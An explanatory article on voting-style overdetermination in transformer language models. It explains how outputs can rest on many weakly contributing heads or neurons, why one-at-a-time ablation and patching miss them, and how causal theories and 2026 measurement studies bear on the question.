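# Voting-style overdetermination: neural network outputs that rest on many weak components

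## Network components, their contributions and the tests used on them

In voting-style overdetermination, many parts of a neural network each push weakly towards the same output. More of them do so than are needed to produce it, so removing any one leaves the output unchanged, just as removing one vote from a landslide election leaves the winner unchanged. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal parts to work out what computation it performs, because the field's standard experiment is to disable one part and check whether the output changes. The pattern is also related to an older problem in the philosophy of causation, which is how to credit an outcome to its causes when no single one of them was necessary.

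Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Its attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Its feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs, contain thousands of neurons and transform the information at each position separately. A component is one attention head, one neuron or one learned feature (a pattern of internal activity that an analysis tool has identified as meaningful), treated as a single causal variable. Its activation is its value on a given input.

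### The residual stream and the margin

At each position in the text the transformer keeps a running sum, the residual stream. It is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it starts out as the embedding, the vector that the network stores for the token at that position. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's step as

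$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

where $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Nothing overwrites the vector. A later component can cancel what an earlier one put there, but only by adding its negative.

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the output of every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention layer's output is itself a sum, since the heads work in parallel and each adds its own output. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with no MLPs and set normalization aside (discussed below), but transformers in general have this running sum.

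After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Because the multiplication is linear, each component's part of the vector adds a separate amount to each logit, which can be positive or negative. This amount is the component's contribution to that logit.

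The margin is the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of its strongest rival, and the answer stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Margins are measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm, and a margin of 2 nats makes the answer about seven times as probable as the rival. A component that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to the margin, however active it is.

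Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write out the whole split. For an answer $y$ and a rival $y'$,

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, the $a_i$ are the outputs of the heads and the $m_l$ those of the MLPs. The vector $w$ is the direction along which the two logits differ, and $\rho$ is the overall size of the final vector, by which the transformer divides before it computes logits. They checked the formula on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, which had to label a sentence after seeing twelve labelled examples. The summed contributions matched the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. The average margin was 0.68. Attention in layers 30–35 supplied +0.66 of it and attention in layers 21–29 another +0.14, while the late MLPs took away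 0.11. (Gao and Gao subtract the wrong label's score from the correct label's, so their margin goes negative when the model errs. Where the model is right and the other label is its closest rival, the two definitions agree.)

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions in eighteen models and found that the negative ones, which push away from the predicted token, totaled a median of seven times the net. A typical logit is therefore a small difference between two large opposing sums.

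A component's contribution can differ from its causal effect for two reasons. First, the divisor $\rho$ depends on every component, so removing one slightly rescales all the others. Analysts often hold $\rho$ fixed and accept the error, which can be small. In an example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), contributions computed this way overshot the exact margin of 4.31 by 0.04. The second, more serious reason is that the formula counts only what a component writes directly to the logit, and leaves out its effects through later components. When Gao and Gao swapped the sentence to be labelled for one of the opposite class, attention in layers 21–29, where most of the lookup of the matching label takes place, directly wrote only about a quarter of the resulting change in margin. Yet on a related set of prompts, copying the outputs of twenty lookup heads from the swapped prompt into the original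 reproduced sixty percent of the change. Later heads and MLPs had turned what the lookup heads added into logits, an effect that can be found only by intervening.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher replaces a component's activation with another value, runs the rest of the network, and compares the margin before and after. A replacement is necessary because later layers need a number to compute with. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average activation over some set of inputs, and a resampled value, which is the component's activation on a different input.

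None of these values is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero but calls this choice arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect a component's resting state to be zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a long list of features. Zero is the default for these features because most of them are off at any moment. The average is computed from real activations but may not be a real activation itself. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that all lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre, a point that no input produces. A resampled value avoids this problem but introduces information about the other input.

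The choice of replacement value mattered greatly in a test that Gao and Gao ran on 67 heads they had identified as doing the labelling. They kept those heads and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin on one kind of label fell from +1.13 to −0.79. This was not evidence against the 67 heads, because the margin was −0.83 when they kept a random set of the same size and −0.82 when they kept no heads. The replacement had pushed the network so far from its normal operation that the test could not distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones, which it could do when the replacements were averages from matched prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that studies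 often leave implicit, though the outcome depends on them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on one scale. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and looked at neurons whose activation differs between the two. On their scale, a neuron's natural activation is a dose of +1, its activation on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. The dose that zero ablation or mean ablation produces varies from prompt to prompt, so the same procedure removes more of the signal in some cases than in others. Resampling produces the dose of whichever input supplied the value. They also found that many later neurons reduce the answer's margin in the intact network and reduce it less as the signal fades, so ablating a neuron lowers the margin by less than that neuron contributed. This was true of 52 of the 81 later directions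 they tested, but they had chosen the candidates for their visible ties to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more controlled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves towards "Rome". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the comparison excludes the components that handle those shared features and isolates the ones that deal with the landmark.

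An activation can be transplanted in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Resampled ablation is a form of noising when the replacement activation comes from the corrupted prompt. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, using a toy network in which components A and B feed an output C. If C needs both A and B (AND), corrupting either one breaks the output but restoring only one does nothing, so noising is better at detecting the components. If C needs only one of the two (OR), corrupting A does nothing because B still carries the signal,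 but restoring A is enough to bring the output back, so denoising is better.

Now suppose that C needs at least 161 of 200 equal inputs. If an experimenter corrupts one input, the remaining 199 are still enough. If the experimenter instead restores one input in a run where all 200 are corrupted, C is still 160 inputs short. Either test, applied to each input in turn, makes all 200 look irrelevant if it only checks whether the output changed.

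A finer measure, such as the margin between logits, can detect a single component's contribution. Suppose each of the 200 components adds 0.05 nats to the margin when clean and nothing when corrupted, and the rest of the network subtracts a constant 8. The margin is then 10 − 8 = 2. It would still be just positive with 161 clean components and exactly zero with 160. Corrupting one component lowers the margin to 1.95, and restoring one in a fully corrupted run raises it from −8 to −7.95. Neither change alters the answer, but both show up in the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for this reason. Accuracy and rank change only when the scores cross some threshold, and the whole effect may then be attributed to the one component that happened to push them across. Probability misleads in another way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point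 or by 40, depending on its starting value. However, an effect of 0.05 nats is easy to lose in noise, and it shows only that a component moved the score, not that it caused the answer.

Researchers use these tests to find circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. They usually begin by patching components one at a time, and they are unlikely to include a component that seems to have no effect at that stage.

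### Networks as causal models

Asking what caused an answer, rather than what moved its score, requires a definition of cause, and such definitions are usually stated in terms of structural causal models. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe such a model as a set of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables. Each remaining, or endogenous, variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of the others. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, and if the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the equations again gives what would have happened if the variable had taken that value.

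A neural network fits this scheme unusually well. The prompt is the context, the activations are the endogenous variables, and the layers supply the equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes this out for a network with two hidden layers, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ and $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Setting a neuron in $H_2$ to zero is an intervention on one coordinate of $H_2$, and patching replaces a variable's value with the one it had in another run. The input and the intervention fully determine the result. In medicine or economics the equations are mostly guesswork, but anyone with a network's weights can read the equations off and rerun the system as often as they like. Mueller remarks that the network is a complete causal graph of its own behaviour. The weights do not determine which variables to use, however. These could be neurons, heads, features or whole layers, and Chockler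 and Halpern warn that this choice is often less obvious than the equations.

The simplest account of causation to use with such a model is counterfactual dependence, in which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Hume offered a version in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis made it precise in 1973. An ablation experiment applies the same test to a component, and Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory with little attention to its known faults. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, the test identifies none of them, and Mueller expects methods built on it to miss such causes systematically.

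Votes can be overlooked in the same way even when no single vote is sufficient. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with eleven voters and two candidates. Let $V_1, \dots, V_{11}$ be the votes, each 1 for the eventual winner and 0 for the opponent, and let $W$ equal 1 when the votes add up to at least 6. If the count is 6–5, changing any one of the six supporting votes to 0 lowers the total to 5 and makes the winner lose, so each of those six voters counts as a cause of the victory.

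If the count is instead 11–0, setting $V_1$ to 0 lowers the total to 10 and leaves $W$ at 1. The same is true of every other vote. The equation for $W$ contains only these eleven votes, yet under simple counterfactual dependence none of them is a cause of the unanimous victory, whereas the narrow victory had six causes. Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by testing each vote after hypothetical changes to some of the others.

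## What voting-style overdetermination is

Majority rule in an eleven-voter election requires "at least 6 of 11" votes. Many other arrangements of causes follow the same pattern, "at least $q$ of $n$", where $n$ is the number of components that could support an output and $q$, the quota, is the minimum number that must support it.

At $q = 1$, this is like a firing squad in which every shot would kill. Five soldiers fire, and the prisoner would still have died if any one of them had not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal network of this kind, an OR of two nodes that each copy the same input.

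When $q = n$, the rule requires unanimity, as with a jury that convicts only if all twelve jurors agree. Any one juror can prevent a conviction. Removing components one at a time shows that each one matters in this case, because every removal changes the outcome.

The quotas in between are voting. No single vote is enough to win and, if the winner has votes to spare, no single vote is necessary either. The quota alone does not show whether there were votes to spare. A 6–5 win and a 7–4 win happen under the same rule, but each of the six winning votes was necessary and none of the seven was. If $s$ is the number of components that actually support the output, voting-style overdetermination is the case

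$$1 < q < s \le n.$$

Real components rarely have equal votes. Suppose the supporting components contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and the rest of the network pushes the other way with total strength $T$. The output stands if the contributions add up to more than $T$, and the margin $m$ is the difference. A component cannot produce the output alone if $c_i \le T$, and it is not necessary if $c_i < m$. When the largest contribution meets both conditions, all the others do too. (This is exact only if removing one component leaves the other contributions as they were, which in a real network is at best roughly true.)

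### The running example

In the earlier example, 200 components each add 0.05 nats against an opposition of 8, which leaves a margin of 2. All 200 support the answer, so $n = s = 200$. The answer is strictly ahead only with at least 161 of them, so $q = 161$. It still leads after any 39 are removed, but removing one more produces a tie. In general, the smallest removal that undoes the output has $n - q + 1$ components, which is 40 here.

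Any 161 of the 200 components are enough to produce the answer, but the other 39 are not a spare copy of the mechanism. If an experimenter splits the network into two halves of 100, each half supplies 5 nats against an opposition of 8, and neither produces the answer. Any two groups large enough to produce it share at least 122 members.

The example therefore falls outside a common definition of overdetermination, which requires an effect to have several causes that are each sufficient alone. It fits a looser definition, which requires only two or more distinct sets of causes, with each set sufficient for the effect. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, reports that this looser definition is common in the literature. It is the useful one for networks because few of their components could produce an answer alone.

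### Preemption

An effect can survive the removal of its cause without being overdetermined. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, retells a standard case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test of counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test, even though it caused the bottle to break.

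Philosophers call this preemption: one cause produces the effect and prevents another from producing it. To capture the difference, Halpern gives the model separate variables for throwing and for hitting. The variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

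If the two rocks hit the bottle at the same time, both "hits" variables are 1, so freezing Billy's at its actual value keeps the bottle broken whether or not Suzy throws. Under Halpern's definition, a cause is a set of variables whose joint change would undo the outcome, possibly with other variables frozen at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set is enough. The cause here is therefore the pair of throws, and each throw is part of it. Any six votes form such a set in the 11–0 election, as do any 40 components in the running example.

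Voting resembles the simultaneous throws in that no vote stops another from counting. This difference from preemption affects what an experimenter can find. Mueller classes backup heads and self-repair as preemption. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) lists both among the reasons why a single ablation can be a misleading measure of a component's role. Mueller suggests looking for such backups by ablating a component already known to matter and checking whether others begin to affect the output. In the running example this search finds nothing, because the remaining 199 components each still add 0.05 nats after one ablation, and none becomes pivotal until 39 others have been removed.

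Mueller also claims that ordinary ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect or the experimenter measures the outcome in more detail than whether it occurred. With a perfect backup and a yes-or-no outcome, the preempting cause, Suzy's throw, fails the but-for test too. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) accordingly treats preemption and overdetermination as two ways the but-for test can fail.

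### How the choice of effect sets the quota

So far the effect has been the emitted token, on the assumption that the model always emits the token with the highest score. The exact margin behaves quite differently, since the loss of any one of the 200 components changes it. Between these two effects lie others, each with its own quota:

| Effect | Quota (of 200) | Smallest removal that undoes it |
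|---|---:|---:|
| Margin above −8 | 1 | 200 |
| Margin above 0 (the answer wins) | 161 | 40 |
| Margin above 1 | 181 | 20 |
| Margin above 1.95 | 200 | 1 |

The network, the input and the activations are the same in every row. The top row is a firing squad, since any one component is enough to lift the margin above −8, and the bottom row is unanimity, since every component is needed. Whether an output is overdetermined therefore depends on both the network and how the person asking describes the output.

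If the model instead samples its next token, the natural effect to study is the answer's probability, which again depends on every component. If the answer and its rival are the only possible tokens, a margin of 2 gives the answer a probability of about 88.1 percent, and a margin of 1.95 gives it about 87.5 percent.

Describing an effect more finely can make overdetermination disappear, but this is more useful for preemption than for voting. In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), Halpern and Pearl consider a bottle variable with three values: unbroken, broken by Suzy's rock and broken by Billy's rock. Removing Suzy's throw changes the value and removing Billy's does not, so the but-for test now gives the intuitive answer that Suzy's throw was the cause. In the voting case, taking the exact margin as the effect makes all 200 components necessary and ranks them equally, including those that pushed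 towards the rival answer. Similarly, the exact tally of a 7–4 election depends on the four losing votes as much as on the seven winning ones. Someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer would not normally accept the components that opposed it as part of the reason.

### Mueller's argument and his concession

Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes, which he expects to be common in neural networks. He grants that simultaneous, independently sufficient causes are rare in everyday life, which is why the rock-throwing examples feel contrived. But all the neurons in an MLP layer act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects on later computation. He also points out that engineers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a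 dispensable component may simply have no effect on the inputs in question, rather than an effect that other components share.

His central example is two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation to roughly the level that produces the behaviour. With both active, the level rises only slightly further because the response has flattened out. An experimenter who ablates each neuron separately sees a tiny effect each time and concludes that neither matters. The two neurons can represent different things. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while the third predicts country names. Their effects would be almost indistinguishable on a narrow set of prompts, though a more varied set could separate them.

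Mueller expects two objections. One is that missing a few components matters little when the search covers so many. He replies that some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others. The missed components would then not be a random sample, and researchers would get a distorted picture of what the network represents.

The other objection is that networks are continuous, so their components shouldn't be divided into those that cause an effect and those that don't. Lewis had moved in this direction by 2000, when he defined causation as influence on how an effect occurs. Mueller answers that researchers start with continuous effects but then keep only components above some cutoff, which again divides them into causes and non-causes. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.1 nats would exclude all 200 components, although together they decide the answer.

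As remedies, he recommends searching over sets of components and injecting high activations into inactive ones to see whether the behaviour appears. He concedes that nobody can test every combination and suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Neither greedy search nor injection is an obvious fit for voting. If the search scores each step by whether the answer changed, every step before the fortieth removal gets the same score, so it has to use the margin instead. Injecting one component at its normal strength into a run where the others are inactive still leaves the answer far behind.

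At the end of the paper Mueller makes a concession that considerably narrows the argument. When several components push a network towards the same effect, he writes, their contributions will often be additive "rather than truly *redundant*". Each then makes a measurable difference to the size of the effect, and an experimenter can find it. He adds that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. There were known cases of preemption, evidence that redundancy was common, and demonstrations that overdetermination was possible. (Later work, including the groups of heads that Gao and Gao found to be weak singly and strong together, bears on this.)

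The concession is right about his two-neuron example, where the response flattens and even a fine measurement misses each neuron's effect. How often networks contain anything similar is an open question. The concession matters less for voting, because components can be additive and still overdetermine an answer. Because the effects of the 200 components on the margin add up exactly, the answer can have 39 more supporting components than it needs. Removing the components one at a time can reveal what each contributes to the margin without showing that the answer depended on any of them.

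### Dyrkolbotn's definitions

We can say that each of the 200 components caused the answer, although none was necessary, only under a theory of causation that allows it, and theories of causation disagree. Dyrkolbotn therefore defines the vocabulary for any theory that lists the causes of an outcome in a given causal model, without choosing among such theories.

- An overdetermining cause is on the theory's list but fails the but-for test.
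- A putative cause would pass the but-for test in some hypothetical situation. To reach that situation one may change variables on the list and freeze others at their actual values, but the candidate itself keeps its actual value.
- A preempted cause is a putative cause that is not on the list.

If a theory lists all 200 components as causes, each is an overdetermining cause. Each is also a putative cause, because removing 39 others makes it pivotal. Billy's late throw is a putative cause too, since it becomes decisive if Suzy does not throw, but it is a preempted cause because Halpern's theory does not list it as a cause.

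The restriction on which variables one may change affects what counts as a cause. Dyrkolbotn considers people who voted for Trump in 2016. Those in Pennsylvania count as putative causes of his victory, because one can make any of them pivotal by taking away other votes for him. Those in New York, a state he lost, don't count, because making one of them pivotal would require turning votes against him into votes for him. The New York voters are like a network component that pushes towards switching on a later neuron that stays off. The component could have mattered only if some of the components that opposed it had supported it instead.

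Dyrkolbotn argues that "preemption requires proof". A possible cause should count as a cause unless a further variable shows that something blocked it, as the variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle does. He applies this to a poisoning in which one dose is lethal, Jane gives Bob half a dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's definition, Jane is not part of the cause, because Bob would have lived if Julie alone had given him nothing, so no smallest set of changes that saves him includes Jane's action. Under Dyrkolbotn's rule she should count, because nothing blocked her poison. He also finds that the result under Halpern's definition depends on what Julie could have done instead. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her action saves Bob only if Jane's action changes too, so Jane becomes part of the cause.

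In a network, the experimenter sets those alternatives by choosing the replacement value for an ablation. Suppose one component contributes 9 nats and twenty others contribute 0.05 each, against an opposition of 8. If the experimenter replaces the large component's activation with one that contributes nothing, that alone changes the answer, and the twenty small components are not part of any cause under Halpern's definition. If the replacement is an average activation that still contributes 7.5 nats, the answer keeps a margin of 0.5, and changing it requires ablating ten of the small components as well. All twenty are now parts of causes, although the original run is the same. This problem does not arise when the components are equal, since any theory that treats them alike must count all of them as parts of causes or none.

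### Is this a problem only for interpretability?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a component may have had a causal role even if ablating it has no effect. His example is a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike occur together. He argues that every science that finds causes by intervening has to deal with overdetermined effects, so they do not count against interpretability in particular. Neuroscientists, for example, face the same difficulty when they stimulate or suppress part of a brain. If the objection invalidated the study of networks, it would also invalidate much of biology.

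He adds that people who study networks are unusually well placed to deal with overdetermination. Anyone with a model's weights can rerun the model on the same input with one component changed, whereas nobody can go back to the night of the fire and prevent the lightning. Finding that two causes were each sufficient is also part of the explanation. If biologists learn that a beaver builds its dam both because it hears running water and because it copies other beavers, they have learned why it builds.

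This is a good reply to the claim that interventions cannot in principle reveal causes that act together, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty. With two suspected causes of a fire, there are only a few cases to test. The most informative is the one with both the lightning and the grease fire removed, because if the house still burns, there might be a third cause. In the running example, removing each of the 200 components separately never changes the answer. To change it, an experimenter has to remove 40 of those components at once, and 40 chosen at random from a network of 10,000 would on average include fewer than one of them.

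## How many components one output rests on

The example with 200 equal components is invented, and only measurement can show whether real outputs resemble it. Most of the measurements come from preprints posted in 2026, which other groups have had little time to check. The measurements seem to conflict badly, with counts of the components behind a single prediction ranging from two to more than 200,000.

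### Dozens of heads behind one label

The best evidence for outputs that rest on many weak components comes from Gao and Gao's labelling task, which they tested on three open models of similar size, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B. The model labels a new sentence using arbitrary labels from earlier examples, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In their account, writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. Reader heads in the upper layers then retrieve the labels whose class matches the new sentence. Copier heads in the last six layers convert the retrieved information into logits, while "brake" heads suppress the label that appeared most recently.

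Qwen3-4B has about twenty writers and about ninety readers. No single writer accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect of changing an example's class, but the top twenty together accounted for 64 to 92 percent. Removing six named writers had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. The margin averaged about 1.3 nats, and removing any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02.

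Llama-3.2-3B is a more extreme case. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16–27, one at a time. No removal moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of the removals moved it by 0.03 or less. But when they took the 24 heads ranked in this search as suppressing the margin most and removed them together on new prompts, the margin rose by 1.90 nats. Removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12.

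Gao and Gao argue that a model uses many heads because each one adds little to the output, rather than because each has little information about the sentence's class. A single reader head's attention already separates the two classes, if weakly. No head in Qwen3-4B directly wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer, so it takes at least seven of them to write a margin of 1.3 nats. When the margin instead shifts by that amount from one prompt to another, the minimum is four, because one head can swing from +0.2 to −0.2. The actual numbers are well above these minimums. When the new sentence changes class, 14 heads supply half of the direct change in margin and 46 supply 80 percent. In SmolLM3-3B, the corresponding numbers are 8 and 45.

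This argument covers only direct contributions, so "at least seven" applies only to the last components in the chain. The removals are better evidence against a single decisive head because they also capture indirect effects, and the largest drop they produced in Qwen3-4B was 0.14 nats. The direct contributions also predicted the effects of removal poorly. They implied that removing the seven copiers with the strongest direct contributions would reduce a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5, but the actual reduction was 0.16, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

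Some steps of the same computation are much more concentrated. In Qwen3-4B, two heads carry 40 percent of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, and three of 72 groups of heads carry about half of the information about which label is which. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of changing the class is spread over many heads, so how concentrated a step is can vary between models.

All these effects are averages over prompts. A head that contributes 0.09 nats makes no difference to an answer that leads by 1.3 nats, but it could decide one that leads by 0.05. The averages therefore show that many weak heads act together, but not how many individual answers would stay the same if one of those heads were removed.

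### Running only the named heads

If the named heads do the labelling, they should be able to do it without the others. Gao and Gao repeated the replacement test described earlier, this time keeping 79 heads instead of 67, along with the late MLPs. At the answer position, they replaced every other head's output with its output from another prompt that used the same pair of labels. The margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats with rare words as labels, and from 0.55 to 0.27 nats with symbols such as "foo" and "bar". When they kept random sets of about the same size instead, the margins were 0.16 and −0.10 nats.

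Adding 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food", brought the total to 189, about a sixth of the model's heads. With this set, the margin exceeded the intact model's by 1.26 nats with rare words and 0.89 with symbols, because the discarded heads had, on balance, opposed the answer. The 189 heads are therefore enough to produce the label, but they do not reproduce the intact model's balance between heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it. The test also leaves every earlier position in the prompt untouched, including those where the writers operate.

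Circuit researchers usually also want a circuit to be minimal, with no unnecessary components. This circuit fails the strict version of that criterion, because removing any one reader or brake from the intact network has little effect. A weaker version counts a head as necessary if removing it matters once certain other heads are gone, but Gao and Gao did not test this. In the running example, all 200 components fail the strict version and pass the weaker one. Failing the strict version is therefore expected of voters and is no reason to drop a head from the circuit.

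Gao and Gao tested whether the twenty readers are interchangeable, as the 200 components are, by amplifying three strong readers to replace the other seventeen. Doubling the output of the three raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels, and removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89. If effects scaled proportionally, quadrupling the output of the three would add about 1.2 nats and more than make up the loss. Instead, the margin stayed 0.46 nats below its intact value, and multiplying the output by eight made the result worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Another possibility is that the amplified outputs pushed later layers outside their normal range, since multiplying by eight damaged the intact model too. Under either explanation, amplifying a few strong heads cannot replace many weaker ones, and a simple count of votes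 leaves out something about how the heads combine.

### Three ways to count the same prediction

Oskin makes the strongest case that predictions rest on few components. His main test model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. It has 46,080 components, counting each neuron and each attention channel, which is one of the 64 numbers that a head produces at each position. For 115 predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 0.3, he asked how many components account for 90 percent of the predicted token's logit.

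The number of components depends on which total the 90 percent refers to. Suppose a logit is the sum of 82 contributions: one of +6, one of +4, forty of +1 and forty of −1. The net is 10. We add contributions, starting with the largest, until we reach the 90 percent target.

- With the net as the total, the target is 9, and two components reach it.
- With the sum of the positive contributions as the total, which is 50, the target is 45. This takes 37 components.
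- If we ignore signs, the total is 90 and the target is 81. This takes 73 components.

On Oskin's model, the median number of components was 53 when measured against the net contribution, 11,974 against the total of the positive contributions, and 23,971 against the total of the absolute contributions. Only the denominator differed between these counts, which used the same predictions and contributions.

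Oskin argues that the net contribution is the right choice because most of the contributions that cancel are unrelated to the answer. He looked for components that suppress a particular rival token and found none. The contributions against a losing token looked no different from those against any other token. He also found that a fixed linear map, applied to whatever vector a layer receives, accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds. He interprets this as maintenance of the residual stream, which the network performs regardless of what it is about to predict.

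This is a good reason not to say that 23,971 components determined the token, but it does not show that 53 did. In the small sum, the net count includes only the two largest contributions, +6 and +4, because it cancels the forty +1s against the forty −1s. Some of the −1s could equally be cancelled against the +6 and the +4, which would leave some of the +1s instead.

Suppose the opposition of 8 nats in the running example comes from a thousand components of 0.008 nats each. It takes 36 components to reach 90 percent of the net margin of 2 nats, 180 to reach 90 percent of the positive total, and 975 to reach 90 percent of the total when signs are ignored. None of these counts equals the quota of 161. If only 36 supporters were active against the full opposition, the answer would trail by 6.2 nats. The net count is close to 40, the smallest number of components whose removal undoes the answer,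 because when supporters are equal, dividing the net margin by one supporter's contribution gives the number whose loss would bring the margin to zero. A small net count therefore shows that the lead is small compared with the largest contributions, but thousands of components may still have helped produce it.

Oskin's count also measures contributions to the answer's own logit, not to its lead over a rival. In six models where he compared a winning token with one that lost at the same position, the loser received 63 to 84 percent of the winner's net push. A component that raises both tokens' logits equally can therefore be among the 53 without adding to the winner's lead.

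### Removing thirteen, keeping eight

As well as adding up contributions, Oskin removed components, largest contribution first, and recorded how many he had to remove before the predicted token changed. The median was thirteen. He describes these as components that a prediction cannot survive losing, which is true of the thirteen together but does not show that each one is necessary. Removing the same number of components at random changed at most 5 percent of predictions.

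For 27 percent of the predictions there was no such number, because the token stayed the same even after removing the whole set of top contributors that made up 90 percent of its logit. These predictions are good candidates for heavily overdetermined outputs, though compensation by other components could also explain them. Compensation in this model was substantial: removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the token's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of their summed contributions, because the outputs of the remaining components changed. On 11 to 28 percent of predictions in Oskin's trained models, removing more components restored a token that a smaller removal had changed, which could not happen if each component's vote were fixed.

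At the other extreme, he shows a case where removing just one attention channel near the bottom of the network changed the predicted token from "have" to another. Predictions from the same model can therefore range from fragile to highly redundant.

For the opposite test, Oskin looked for a small set of components that could produce the token with every other neuron and channel at that position set to zero. His search starts from the components whose removal changed the token. If some of them no longer receive the input they need, the search restores the earlier components that supplied that input. Once the token reappears, it drops the components that aren't needed to keep it. The median set had eight components. Eight random components produced the token on none of the 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so on 7 percent.

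He repeated the measurements on twelve models that other groups had trained. The table gives medians for each, with his own model in the first row. The last column shows how many of the sampled predictions yielded a working small set.

| Model | Count by net | Count by absolute size | Removed to change the token | Kept to produce it | Working sets found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124M | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
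| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 60 | 39,802 | 8 | 3 | 97 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 71 | 55,140 | 8 | 4 | 71 of 150 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76 | 62,299 | 14 | 2 | 100 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 136 | 50,564 | 26 | 2 | 121 of 150 |
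| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 132 | 115,729 | 12 | 3 | 65 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

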